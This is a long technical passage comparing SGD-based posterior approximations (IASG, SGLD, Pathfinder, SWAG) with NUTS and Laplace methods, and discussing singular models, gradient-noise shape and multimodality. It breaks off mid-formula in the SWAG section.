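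A mismatch in shape cannot explain a score as large as the protein model's 1,000.9. By the earlier formula for a well-specified model, (D/2)·log(λ̄/λ_g), that score would require the arithmetic mean of the eight curvatures to be e²⁵⁰ times their geometric mean. One possible cause is that the iterates had not finished settling along a flat direction. Their centre would then be away from the minimum of the loss, and the divergence multiplies the resulting excess loss by N.

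The reference posterior was a Laplace approximation, not a long MCMC run. For the linear regressions, this makes no difference if the model treats the noise variance as known, because the posterior is then exactly Gaussian. The logistic regression has only three features and a lot of data, so its posterior should be nearly Gaussian too. The scores are therefore a fair test of the covariance theory, but they don't show how well SGD approximates skewed or curved posteriors. They also don't show a practical reason to use SGD on these data sets, since computing the reference only required inverting a matrix with about 11 rows.

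Mandt and colleagues also used the iterates for a task that doesn't need accurate error bars. They chose λ, which sets how strongly the prior pulls the coefficients towards zero in a logistic regression with several classes. Maximising the posterior over λ and the coefficients together fails, because the density grows without limit as λ goes to infinity with every coefficient at zero. They instead ran fixed-step SGD on the coefficients while adjusting λ with shrinking steps, so that λ depended on the whole spread of the iterates. This avoids the separate fit that cross-validation would need for each candidate λ. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits and 500,000 forest records, the results were similar to those from black-box variational inference (BBVI).

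### A race between three samplers

To compare speed, Mandt and colleagues simulated a linear regression with 10,000 data points and ten independent inputs of equal variance. They ran 100 independent chains each of IASG (the sampler that averages SGD iterates over one pass), SGLD and NUTS for up to 10,000 passes. IASG and SGLD used minibatches of 10. At each stage they compared each sampler's estimates of the largest and smallest posterior variances with the true values.

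When the chains started at the posterior's peak, IASG, SGLD and NUTS all gave reasonable estimates. IASG settled much sooner than the others, with a slight bias in the smallest variance. SGLD's estimates still varied a lot between chains after 10,000 passes, because its steps shrink over time. From random starts, IASG recovered more of the posterior's covariance than SGLD or NUTS. NUTS uses the full data set for every gradient, even far from the peak, where a rough gradient would be enough.

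The bias should have been more than slight. IASG's step size was 0.003, so if the residual variance was 1, a pass lasted only three relaxation times. The averaging formula then gives variances 32% too small in every direction. A step of 0.03 would have reduced the shortfall to about 3%.

This problem is also unusually easy for SGD. All the curvatures are nearly equal, so plain SGD with a suitable step size would match the posterior without any averaging. NUTS also samples such a posterior easily, using only a few gradients per draw, so most of IASG's advantage comes from the run-in. Equal numbers of passes also don't take equal time. With minibatches of 10, one pass is 1,000 separate updates, which usually take longer than a single gradient over all 10,000 points because each update has a fixed overhead.

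### Pathfinder: a Gaussian from an optimiser's path

An optimiser that uses full-data gradients leaves a more informative path than SGD, because differences between its gradients reflect only curvature, not minibatch noise. Zhang, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in *Pathfinder*, turned this into a method for approximating posteriors. It relies on L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the inverse Hessian from how the gradient changed over its last few steps. The method works as follows:

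1. Start at a random point, usually far from the peak, and run L-BFGS until it stops improving.
2. At each point θ on the path, build a Gaussian. Its covariance V is the current estimate of the inverse Hessian of −log p, where p is the posterior density, and its centre is θ + V·∇log p(θ).
3. Draw five values from each Gaussian q and average log p − log q over them. The unknown constant in p is the same for every Gaussian, so the highest average indicates the lowest KL(q‖p).
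4. Return 100 draws from the winning Gaussian.

In the running example, L-BFGS with exact line searches recovers A⁻¹/N after two steps. Pathfinder would therefore get the correct 0.01 and 0.05 from three full-data gradients and 10 or 15 loss evaluations, whereas HMC needs roughly 250 passes to get within 10%. Pathfinder resembles the quadratic fit described earlier more than the early-stopping method of Duvenaud and colleagues does. Their method needs a whole optimisation run for every draw.

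Pathfinder stores each covariance as a diagonal matrix plus a correction of rank at most 12, so memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Because the rank is limited, Pathfinder can miss some correlations when there are many.

Pathfinder considers the whole path, not just its end, because some posteriors have no usable peak. In many hierarchical models, where a group of parameters shares an unknown variance, the density grows without limit as that variance goes to zero. The region near zero is so narrow that it contains very little probability. L-BFGS follows the rising density into this region, but Pathfinder can choose a Gaussian from earlier on the path.

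A single run of Pathfinder can also get stuck at a minor peak. The multi-path version does 20 runs and resamples the pooled draws with weights proportional to p/q, which removes most draws from unimportant regions.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 49 models from posteriordb, a public collection with 10,000 nearly independent reference draws for each model. They measured error by the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one sample must move to turn it into the other. They compared both versions with ADVI, a widely used automatic form of BBVI, and with short runs of NUTS in Stan, a popular program for Bayesian statistics. Each NUTS run had 75 iterations, and they kept only the last point.

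ADVI had more than twice the error of single-path Pathfinder on 27 of the 49 models with a diagonal covariance, and on 36 with a full covariance. The short NUTS runs had more than twice Pathfinder's error on 17. Pathfinder had more than twice the error of the short runs on only one model, a hidden Markov model with several peaks, and the multi-path version largely solved that problem.

On average, a short NUTS run took 67 times as many gradient evaluations as a Pathfinder run and 14 times as many log density evaluations. ADVI took about 60 and 28 times as many as Pathfinder. Multi-path Pathfinder uses 20 runs, so it needs about a third as many gradient evaluations as one short NUTS run but more log density evaluations. The 20 runs can proceed in parallel, though, and together they supply 100 draws instead of one.

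Pathfinder matched the accuracy NUTS had reached after 75 iterations, which are only the first part of a normal warm-up. This doesn't show that Pathfinder is as accurate as a finished HMC run, which Zhang and colleagues used as the standard for measuring everything else.

When the method fails, it mostly underestimates the uncertainty. In a Poisson regression with a crescent-shaped posterior, the draws filled only a small part of the crescent, which is the usual effect of minimising KL(q‖p). In a model of ovarian cancer with 3,075 parameters and an estimated several hundred posterior peaks, the default starting points led to the peak where nearly all coefficients are zero, and the predictions were very poor.

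A third case was a model of motorcycle crash data with 66 parameters, some of which the data hardly determine. Resampling produced 100 draws with only four distinct values, which means that the Gaussians fit the posterior badly. Increasing the optimiser's memory to 100 steps made the estimated means reasonable, but the draws still covered too small a region.

### Using the cheap Gaussian to speed up NUTS

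Stan now includes both versions of *Pathfinder*, but its developers say in the manual that the method needs experiments on a wider range of models. Recent papers tend to use it to prepare for MCMC. *Flinch* (2025), a cosmology pipeline, uses Pathfinder only to choose starting points, because Pathfinder could miss parts of a posterior with several peaks. This reduced tuning iterations about fivefold for the MCLMC sampler, with smaller gains for HMC and NUTS.

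MCMC can benefit from an approximation's covariance as well as its starting point, because a change of coordinates based on the covariance makes a long, narrow posterior rounder and easier to sample. *Leveraging Sparsity to Improve No-U-Turn Sampling Efficiency for Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (Monnahan, Thorson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting that covariance on 17 case studies. With a Laplace approximation that exploits the many zeros in the Hessian, NUTS converged 10 to 100 times faster than with Stan's standard methods. The Laplace covariance also worked better than Pathfinder's.

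The method didn't help when the posterior had funnels, heavy tails or several peaks, which no single covariance can describe. Monnahan and colleagues, who include Pathfinder co-author Bob Carpenter, say that ADVI and Pathfinder are not widely used because they can be unstable and their results are hard to validate.

NUTS can also learn a better covariance from its own gradients. Seyboldt, Carlson and Carpenter (2026), in *Preconditioning Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by minimizing Fisher Divergence*, start from the fact that for a one-dimensional Gaussian, the gradient of the log density is −(x − μ)/σ². Two draws and their gradients therefore determine the variance exactly:

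σ² = √(var(x)/var(α)),

where α denotes the gradients. In D dimensions it takes D + 1 draws, so three would be enough in the running example. HMC computes these gradients anyway. On 114 posteriordb models, a version that stores a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank correction was a median of four times as efficient as the default in Stan and PyMC, another popular program. Comparisons with NUTS from 2017 or 2021 therefore make the cheap methods look somewhat better than they would against current software.

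### Searching for contours in cosmology

Cosmologists have tested contour searches against samplers on problems where one likelihood evaluation takes seconds. They work with χ², which for Gaussian errors is −2 times the log-likelihood plus a constant, so χ² rises by 2c where the log-likelihood drops by c.

Daniel, Connolly and Schneider (2012), in *Determining Frequentist Confidence Limits Using a Directed Parameter Space Search*, describe Active Parameter Search (APS). It predicts χ² at new points from nearby points it has already evaluated, using a Gaussian process, a method of interpolation that also estimates its own error. It then evaluates the candidate with the largest value of

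σ − |μ − χ²_lim|,

where μ is the predicted χ², σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and χ²_lim is the value on the contour. The second term favours points near the contour, and the first favours unexplored regions.

APS had the clearest success, on simulated problems with five parameters and two, three or four separate regions of good fit. In 100 runs on each problem, it nearly always found every region within 10,000 evaluations. MCMC, with five chains and 100,000 samples per run, missed at least one region in 50 of 100 runs when there were two regions, 56 when there were three and 87 when there were four.

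On real data the advantage was less clear. Daniel and colleagues fitted six cosmological parameters to measurements of the cosmic microwave background from the WMAP satellite. After 50,000 evaluations, the APS region overlapped well with the region from 460,000 MCMC steps. At 3.3 seconds per evaluation, the APS run would take about two days on one processor and the MCMC run about 18. But the long MCMC run was a reference, and MCMC may not have needed all of it. After 50,000 steps it had converged for some pairs of parameters, though others were still noisy.

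APS also found a slightly worse minimum, with a χ² of 1273.3 instead of 1270.7. Its contour was set 12.6 above the minimum it found, so this error raised the threshold and would make every width of an elliptical region about 10% too large. When Daniel and colleagues converted the evaluated points into a Bayesian credible region, the result was noisy and generally too large. They had no reliable rule for when to stop, and the region was still growing after 50,000 evaluations.

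Daniel and Linder (2017), in *Accelerated Parameter Estimation with DALEχ*, replaced the interpolation with repeated minimisations of a function that rewards points inside the contour and far from those already found. They compared it with MultiNest, a nested sampler, which works inwards through regions of increasing likelihood. MultiNest isn't an MCMC chain of the kind described earlier, so this comparison doesn't give a speed-up over HMC or NUTS. All the likelihoods were artificial:

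| Parameters | Evaluations, DALEχ | Evaluations, MultiNest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | slower than MultiNest | – |
| 12 | 125,000–150,000 | 2.7 million |
| 16 (preliminary test) | 1 million | 75 million |

With 12 parameters, a quicker MultiNest setting converged after 210,000 evaluations but missed the outer parts of the region. DALEχ was slow to cover the region's full width in one narrow direction, and on a strongly curved version of the problem, some runs had not found the whole region after 400,000 evaluations. Like APS, DALEχ has no overall test of convergence.

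Contour search has no advantage over MCMC with four parameters and begins to have one somewhere between 4 and 12. No published test here goes beyond 16. The computation it needs also rises quickly with the number of parameters, D, since the initial search for the minimum alone takes a number of evaluations proportional to D².

DALEχ also saves time over MultiNest only when the likelihood is slow. With 12 parameters, it adds about 0.01 seconds of its own computation to each evaluation, so one likelihood evaluation has to take more than about 0.6 milliseconds for DALEχ to be faster. Many small regressions take less than that. If gradients of the likelihood are available, HMC is the more relevant competitor. Even at 100 gradients per draw, 1,000 HMC draws take 100,000 gradients, which is about as many evaluations as DALEχ needed with 12 parameters. Those draws also describe the whole posterior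 instead of a single contour.

### When a few minutes of NUTS is the better choice

*Going NUTS with ADVI* (2026) reports run times for Prophet, a forecasting model from Facebook. NUTS met the usual convergence criteria after 87 seconds. ADVI converged in 15 seconds with a diagonal covariance and 19 with a full one, so it saved just over a minute. The choice of MCMC method mattered much more, since a basic Metropolis sampler still hadn't converged after two hours.

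NUTS becomes too slow when each gradient takes long to compute. Four chains of 2,000 iterations, with 15 gradients per iteration, need 120,000 gradients. If a gradient takes a millisecond, the run takes roughly two minutes, or 30 seconds with the chains in parallel. If a gradient takes a second, the run takes roughly 33 hours, or eight in parallel.

NUTS is therefore the sensible default for a model with up to a few hundred parameters and a gradient that takes milliseconds, especially when the posterior may be skewed, parameters are strongly correlated, or someone will rely on the intervals. Its diagnostics also catch many failures that would go unnoticed with the faster methods, though not all of them. Zhang and colleagues saw minor peaks severely bias MCMC on 4 of their 49 models.

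Pathfinder makes sense for quick checks while building a model, for choosing starting points, or for fitting the same model thousands of times. For a regular model with a lot of data and few parameters, a Laplace approximation is simpler than any version of SGD. SGD sampling is most useful when the data set is too large for NUTS and the Hessian is too large to compute. None of the regressions that Mandt and colleagues used to compare it with other methods met both conditions.

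The costs below come from the running example unless the table names another problem.

| Method | Cost | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | Finding the peak, plus one D×D matrix | Variances and correlations of a Gaussian posterior | Skew, curved shapes, several peaks |
| Plain SGD | 6.5 passes to relax along θ₂ | Centre and average loss | Relative widths and correlations |
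| SGD, full preconditioner | Half a pass to relax, plus D² memory | Full covariance, even for a wrong model | Non-Gaussian shape |
| IASG | One pass per draw at best | Covariance, if the model is right and steps are large | Flat directions come out too narrow |
| SGLD | 125 passes to relax, with 10% excess variance along θ₁ | Approximate shape | Too wide at practical step sizes |
| Pathfinder | Three gradients; on posteriordb, 1/67 of the gradients of a 75-iteration NUTS run | Location and rough covariance | Too narrow for curved posteriors; can miss peaks |
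| APS and DALEχ | 50,000 evaluations for 6 parameters (APS); about 150,000 for 12 (DALEχ) | Irregular regions; APS also finds separate ones | No reliable stopping rule; no direct marginal variances |
| HMC and NUTS | About 5 passes per draw; 87 seconds for Prophet with NUTS | Skew, curvature and correlations | Slow on very large data sets; can miss separate peaks |

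## Where does the match break down?

The regressions that Mandt and colleagues used have Gaussian or nearly Gaussian posteriors, so they are an easy test of the theory. Mixture models and neural networks violate its assumptions more seriously. Some of these violations ruin the estimated standard deviations, but others have surprisingly little effect.

### A loss with no curvature at its minimum

For a model with one parameter θ, N = 10,000 data points and the loss L = θ⁴, the second derivative of the loss is 12θ². This is zero at the minimum, so the Laplace approximation gives θ an infinite variance. The actual posterior is proportional to exp(−Nθ⁴), which has a flat top, steep sides and a standard deviation of 0.058.

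A level set gives a finite but inexact answer. For c = ½, its edge is where Nθ⁴ = ½, at θ = 0.084, so **the half-unit level set overstates the standard deviation by 45%** and contains 85% of the posterior instead of the usual 68%. For c = 2, the edge is at 0.119, and half of that is 0.059, only 2% too wide. This close match is a coincidence, because a different loss would need a different c, which can't be determined without knowing the shape of the posterior.

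The quadratic fit to SGD's path does worse because the curvature it estimates depends on where the iterates are. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.0139, as in the running example, the fit gives θ a standard deviation of 0.21, more than three times too large.

This non-quadratic loss breaks the Gaussian formulas, but SGD can still sample correctly if the gradient noise is constant. With one parameter and small steps, its stationary distribution is proportional to exp(−2Sθ⁴/(εc)), where c is now the variance of the single-example gradients. Setting ε = 2S/(Nc) gives the exact posterior, including its flat top. Sampling becomes inaccurate when the noise varies too, as it usually does in models with losses like this one.

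### Singular models and the local learning coefficient

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) calls a model regular if different parameter values always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, and singular otherwise. For a correct model, the Fisher information matrix is the Hessian of the expected loss.

Neural networks are singular because many changes to their weights leave the output unchanged. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights that lead into it and halving the weights that lead out, for example, has no effect on the network's output. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists several other such changes, including swapping two hidden units and altering the outgoing weights of a unit that never activates. The Hessian of a trained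 network typically has a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026).

With so many flat directions, the volume of a level set is a better guide to the posterior than its curvature. In a regular model the level set is nearly an ellipsoid, and each of its D widths grows with the square root of the drop in log posterior. Its volume therefore grows as (drop)^(D/2). Near a minimum of a singular model, the volume grows as

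(drop)^λ,

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. It equals D/2 in a regular model and can be much smaller in a singular one. Some examples:

| Loss | Parameters D | D/2 | λ at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁² + θ₂² | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| θ₁², with θ₂ irrelevant | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| θ⁴ | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| θ₁⁴θ₂² | 2 | 1 | ¼ |

Murfet and colleagues interpret 2λ as the effective number of parameters, although it need not be a whole number.

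This undermines two earlier shortcuts, because both the chi-squared table for converting a drop into a probability and the method of tuning SGD until its average drop equals D/2 assume that λ = D/2. For the loss θ⁴, the posterior's average drop is ¼ instead of ½, so SGD tuned this way would stay too far from the minimum. In a network with millions of redundant parameters, the error could be very large.

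Murfet and colleagues also tested how a Gaussian approximation to the posterior affects predictions. They trained small networks, froze all but the last two layers, and approximated the posterior over the remaining 18 parameters with either NUTS or a Laplace approximation. The Laplace predictions had at least ten times the error of the alternatives. With so few parameters, limits on computation or memory can't explain the larger error. They expected a Laplace approximation to be sound for the last layer alone, where the model is regular. This supports the common practice of treating only that layer as uncertain.

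### A mixture model with a bent posterior

A small mixture model shows how singularity affects the centre of SGD's distribution. The tutorial *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* draws 200 points from an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means 0 and 0.3 and variance 1. The model's two parameters are the second component's share, a, and its mean, b. When either parameter is zero, the other has no effect, so the best-fitting region is a curved ridge close to a cross-shaped set of parameters that all describe a single normal distribution.

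With minibatches of 10 and a step size of 0.1, the centres are as follows:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0.485 | 0.144 |
| Mean of the SGD iterates | 0.308 | 0.200 |
| Posterior mean | 0.342 | 0.238 |

In the theory of Mandt and colleagues, the SGD iterates are centred on the best fit, but here they clearly are not. Their average is closer to the posterior mean than the best fit is, at a distance of 0.05 instead of 0.17. A Laplace approximation would have the wrong centre as well as the wrong shape, so the average iterate would be a better estimate of a typical parameter value.

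I wouldn't generalise from one data set.

The posterior mean also depends on where the flat prior is cut off, here at b = −0.5 and b = 1. The tutorial searches for the best fit with 100,000 very small gradient steps, which may not be enough to reach the end of such a flat ridge.

### Noise that changes with the parameters

Constant gradient noise is a safe assumption in the running example, but not always for the loss θ⁴. Suppose this loss comes from a regression that predicts y as √2·θ²·x, fitted to data in which x and y are unrelated and both have variance 1. The gradient from one example is then about −2√2·θxy, which has variance 8θ², so the noise vanishes at θ = 0.

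Each SGD step now multiplies θ by a random factor close to 1. The logarithm of that factor is slightly negative on average, so θ slowly shrinks towards zero and never spreads out again, even though the step size is fixed. The posterior standard deviation is still 0.058, while SGD's falls to zero. No choice of ε or S fixes this, even though the model is correct and has only one parameter.

Noise that grows away from the minimum has the opposite effect. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) works through a least-squares problem with one parameter, standard normal data, minibatches of one and a step size of ½:

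W ← (1 − ½X²)·W − ½XY

The input X affects both the pull towards zero and the noise. The earlier discrete formula, which assumes constant noise, gives W a variance of 1/3. Squaring the update and averaging gives a variance of 1, three times as large. The distribution also has a power-law tail with an exponent of about 2.9, so doubling a large value cuts the probability of exceeding it only about 7.5-fold, far less than under a Gaussian. These settings are extreme, and the constant-noise formula becomes accurate again with smaller steps or larger minibatches.

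The noise in language model training seems to grow with the gradient. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports experiments with nanoGPT, a small language model, in which the average size of the noise rose in proportion to the size of the gradient. This result applies more to the descent than to the final phase near a minimum, which is the phase that matters for sampling.

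In networks, the noise also follows the curvature less closely than C = A suggests. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, compared the largest eigenvalues of the two matrices and sometimes found differences of more than a factor of ten, both near minima and far from them. The noise is also extremely uneven across directions. In a small trained image classifier, the k-th largest eigenvalue of C fell roughly as k^(−1.26), which makes the thousandth about 6,000 times smaller than the first. If the curvatures followed the same law, plain SGD's smallest possible KL divergence from the posterior in the first thousand directions would be about 930, compared with 0.96 in the running example.

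### Is the noise heavy-tailed?

Mandt and colleagues used the central limit theorem to justify assuming Gaussian noise, which requires single-example gradients to have finite variance. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that this variance may be infinite in deep learning. They proposed modeling the noise with an *α-stable* distribution, which is Gaussian when α = 2. When α is smaller, its variance is infinite and the tails of its density fall as 1/|x|^(α+1). The noise looked heavy-tailed in all their experiments on image classifiers, and increasing the minibatch size made little difference.

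Xie and colleagues replied that this line of work had pooled the gradient entries of many parameters instead of measuring the noise in SGD, which is the variation of one parameter's gradient from minibatch to minibatch. The pooled entries look heavy-tailed because some parameters have much larger gradients than others. They tested both the pooled entries and the noise on LeNet, a small image classifier with 62,006 parameters, using minibatches of 100 and keeping the weights fixed. Before training, the pooled entries fitted a power law in 82% of iterations. Across minibatches, no parameter's noise fitted a power law, and 67% of parameters passed a test for Gaussian noise. After training, 57% passed.

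So the noise of many parameters is neither Gaussian nor a power law. In *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Battash and Lindenbaum (2023) responded to the criticism by measuring individual parameters across minibatches, using a sample of 150 from each of three larger image classifiers. An α-stable distribution had 27% to 53% less fitting error than a Gaussian. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the Gaussian is a special case of the α-stable distribution, and an extra adjustable number nearly always improves a fit. When they used the same α for every parameter, the α-stable distribution fit worse than the Gaussian in all three networks.

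Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, say that the exact tail distribution of gradient noise is still debated, and they avoid taking a side by assuming only that the tails are no heavier than roughly lognormal. They also point out that a finite data set has a largest gradient at any fixed parameter value, so the noise there is bounded. Its variance is therefore finite, though rare examples may still produce very large steps.

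The dispute over the noise's shape matters fairly little for estimating standard deviations, because the covariance equation depends only on the means and variances of the steps. When the steps are small, each iterate also sums the noise from many minibatches, so the iterates are closer to Gaussian than the noise is. Heavy tails would still make C hard to estimate from a short run, and could make extreme iterates more common than they would be under a Gaussian. But noise that changes with θ seems a much bigger problem than noise with the wrong shape.

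### More than one minimum

Suppose a loss has two equally deep minima half a unit apart, with posterior standard deviations of 0.01 around one and 0.05 around the other. The wider one holds five sixths of the posterior probability, and the standard deviation of the whole posterior is 0.19. An SGD run that stays near the narrow minimum would estimate that standard deviation as 0.01 at best. Its iterates would look settled, with no sign that the run had missed the wider minimum.

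How long a run stays in a basin depends on the noise, so the heavy-tail dispute matters here. The exponentially long escape times mentioned earlier assume Gaussian noise, under which SGD has to climb out of a basin step by step. Under α-stable noise, Şimşekli and colleagues explain, a single large jump can carry the parameters out, and the escape time depends mainly on the basin's width. SGD would then spend longer in wide basins, however shallow they were. The posterior in the example above favours the same basins, but it also weights a basin by its depth, so SGD would still not be a correct sampler.

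In large networks, the basins may not be separate. Experiments that Huang and Deng review found paths of nearly constant low loss between solutions from different training runs. They also cite a proof by Nguyen that, in sufficiently large networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, every level set is connected and extends to infinity. Even without barriers, a run that stays in one stretch of a long valley misses the rest of the posterior, as a run in a separate basin would. If the valley extends to infinity, the posterior's width along it is finite only because of the prior.

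An SGD run can miss some of the minima without affecting the uncertainty of its predictions, because swapping hidden units creates a vast number of minima that all make the same predictions. Missing these minima does make the standard deviations of individual weights wrong.

### An equilibrium that circulates

HMC and Metropolis leave the posterior unchanged without any net flow around it, but SGD can keep circulating through parameter space even after its distribution has stopped changing. Chaudhari and Soatto pointed out this possibility for deep networks in 2018.

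Under the four assumptions of Mandt and colleagues, the circulation disappears exactly when AC = CA. The running example has no circulation because both matrices are diagonal. If the gradient noises of θ₁ and θ₂ instead had a correlation of 0.9, which can happen if the model is wrong, the average flow at a step size of 0.038 would circle the minimum once in about 920 steps, or nine passes. This drift is weak compared with the random motion, because a displacement along θ₂ decays in 6.5 passes, before the flow completes one circuit.

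The covariance equation holds with or without the flow, since its derivation doesn't assume zero flow. But a flow invalidates any formula that makes the density of the iterates a function of the loss alone. SGD can also get the widths wrong without a flow, as it does for both widths in the running example.

In real networks the noise is uneven and depends on the parameters, so Huang and Deng conclude that training need not have the familiar kind of equilibrium, whose density depends only on the loss and a temperature. It is unclear how large the circulation is in practice and whether it noticeably changes uncertainty estimates.

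### Which way does noise push along a flat valley?

When the best-fitting parameters form a connected set, the noise can move the iterates along it without increasing the loss. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied where the iterates go when the noise is equally strong in all directions, as in SGLD with very small steps.

For example, the loss θ₁⁴θ₂² is zero along both axes. It rises quadratically away from the θ₁ axis, so λ = ½ there, and with the fourth power of distance away from the θ₂ axis, so λ = ¼ there. If the parameters start on the θ₁ axis, they are in a valley whose width is proportional to 1/θ₁², so it widens towards the origin. Random motion is more likely to lead into the wider part because there is more room there, which produces an average pull towards the origin that grows as 1/θ₁. The parameters reach the origin, cross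 over to the θ₂ axis and stay on it.

Larsson derives the same tendency for a very broad class of losses. The dynamics move from less singular parts of the zero-loss set to more singular ones, where λ is smaller. In large samples the Bayesian posterior also concentrates on the most singular parts, so the dynamics and the posterior agree for this kind of noise.

It's less clear what this means for ordinary SGD. The analysis identifies the limiting motion on each part of the set but doesn't prove that the process converges to it. It also requires a smooth (real-analytic) loss, which excludes ReLU networks. Most importantly, it doesn't cover noise whose covariance follows the Hessian, the case closest to SGD on a well-specified model. That case can be very different, as in the θ⁴ regression, where the noise vanishes at the minimum.

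### Testing samplers where λ is known

The exact posterior of a large network is infeasible to compute, but λ is known for one family of singular models, *deep linear networks*, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. These networks can only compute linear functions, but they are singular because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers changes the weights without changing the output. Aoyagi published a formula for their λ in 2024, and Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark on it.

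The experiment used 100 randomly generated problems in each of four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Each sampler started at the true parameters and took 50,000 steps with minibatches of 500, which amounts to 25 passes through the million data points (N). It sampled from a tempered posterior at about 14 times the ordinary temperature, with a Gaussian prior to keep it near its starting point. The estimate of λ is the average increase in loss from its starting value, measured over the last tenth of the run, multiplied by N and divided by the temperature.

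Hitchcock and Hoogland compared SGLD, two versions of it that adapt the step size for each parameter (based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam), and two samplers with momentum. The adaptive versions did best. They were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less between problems, and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly by λ. Plain SGLD could also be accurate on average, but only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. The advantage of the adaptive versions was less clear in the smallest networks.

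Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version because it is easier to tune. When its step size is too large, its estimates rise far above the theoretical maximum of D/2, whereas the Adam version's estimates get worse gradually, with no clear sign that the step size is too large. A run on a network of the largest class took about four minutes on one GPU.

Existing theory doesn't explain these results. The loss of a deep linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M, so for two or more layers its gradient grows too fast for the standard convergence proofs to apply. Fixed-step Langevin samplers can diverge when gradients grow this fast.

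The benchmark measures only the average loss of the samples, so a sampler can score well even if its distribution has the wrong shape. Hitchcock and Hoogland didn't test plain SGD, but with the KL-optimal step size it would get a perfect score on the running example despite its wrong standard deviations.

### Measuring a level set by the distance to its edge

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) also measures the volume of a level set directly, in a real network. The method starts from the trained weights, chooses a random direction, and searches for the distance r at which the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount. The volume is proportional to the average of r^D over all directions, where D is the number of parameters. The search resembles the ray search in the levelSets package, but with up to 31 million parameters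 instead of five.

They define their level sets by the KL divergence between the predictions of the altered network and those of the original, usually with a threshold of 0.01, rather than by the loss. The divergence has its minimum at the trained weights even if training stopped early, and using it keeps the region more compact. They also weight the volume by the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the weights, because changing the weights in some directions has no effect at all, which would make the unweighted volume infinite.

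High dimensions cause the same difficulty as before, but worse. A few very long directions dominate the average of r^D, and random rays almost never point along them. For an ellipsoid, r² along a typical ray is close to the harmonic mean of the squared widths, while the volume depends on their geometric mean. Plain SGD with the KL-optimal step size also has a variance equal to the harmonic mean, so **a random ray and plain SGD underestimate the wide directions to the same extent**. With 100 parameters, half with a width of 0.01 and half with 0.05, the volume estimated from a typical ray is about 10²¹ times too small.

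Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by choosing directions in which the region is more likely to extend far, based on the running record of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps. This made the volume estimates much larger, and a larger estimate is nearly always more accurate because the method rarely overestimates by much. In the smallest network, with 4,810 parameters, they were surprised to find that a diagonal correction worked far better than the full Hessian, which hardly helped. One explanation they offer is that the directions with the least curvature at the centre are not quite those in which the region extends furthest, which would also be a problem for a Laplace approximation.

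For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of drawing an equivalent network at random is 1 in 10^360,000,000. The volume grew with the threshold at a rate consistent with an exponent of D/2, as if the model were regular, although estimates of λ in other networks are consistently below D/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this is due to their use of KL divergence or the Gaussian weighting. The method itself may also contribute, because there is some curvature along almost any random ray, so r grows as the square root of the threshold and r^D automatically grows as the threshold to the power D/2. Only rays that lie almost entirely in flat directions could reveal a smaller exponent.

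Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that nobody knows how close these volume estimates are to the true values, and they suggest checking them with a slower method based on SGLD. Even an exact volume is a single number for the whole region, so it can't give the variance of any particular parameter.

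## Can one training run measure a neural network's uncertainty as well as full MCMC?

People who use a neural network usually want to know how far to trust its predictions. Papers on the subject use "uncertainty" for three different quantities. *Weight variances* measure how much each weight varies under the posterior. The *predictive distribution* is the average of the network's predicted probabilities over the posterior. *Calibration* is how closely the network's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated network, about 80% of the images labeled with 80% confidence are labeled correctly.

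Methods that use a single training run can calibrate a network well, and the better ones come fairly close to the predictive distribution of a very long HMC run, but the variances they estimate for the weights are mostly wrong.

The running example, treated as a regression with residual variance 1, shows how this can happen. Uncertainty about the parameters adds xᵀΣx to the variance of a prediction for input x. The average over the training inputs is Tr(AΣ), which at SGD's KL-optimal step size equals D/N, or 0.0002, the same as under the posterior. So plain SGD gets the average predictive variance right even though both of its standard deviations are wrong. The errors reappear for unusual inputs, such as one with only the second feature present, where the added variance is 13 times too small. A calibration test would not detect this error, because parameter uncertainty contributes only 0.02%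 of the total variance of a typical prediction.

### SWAG: a Gaussian from the end of a training run

The best-known single-run method is SWAG, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. It extends stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights that SGD visits late in training. SWAG also measures how much those weights vary:

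1. Train the network as usual, then keep running SGD with a fairly large step size, either fixed or cyclic.
2. About once per pass, update a running average of the weights, θ̄, and a running average of their squares.
3. Record the difference between the current weights and θ̄. Keep the last K differences as the columns of a matrix Q.
4. At the end, subtract the square of θ̄ from the average square. This gives a diagonal matrix V of weight variances.
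5. Use a Gaussian with centre θ̄ and covariance ½V + QQᵀ/(2(K−1)) as the approximate posterior.
6. Draw about 30 sets of weights from it and average the 30 networks' predicted probabilities.

A draw never needs the full D×D covariance matrix. It is

θ = θ̄ + V^½z₁/√2 + Qz₂/√(2(K−1)),

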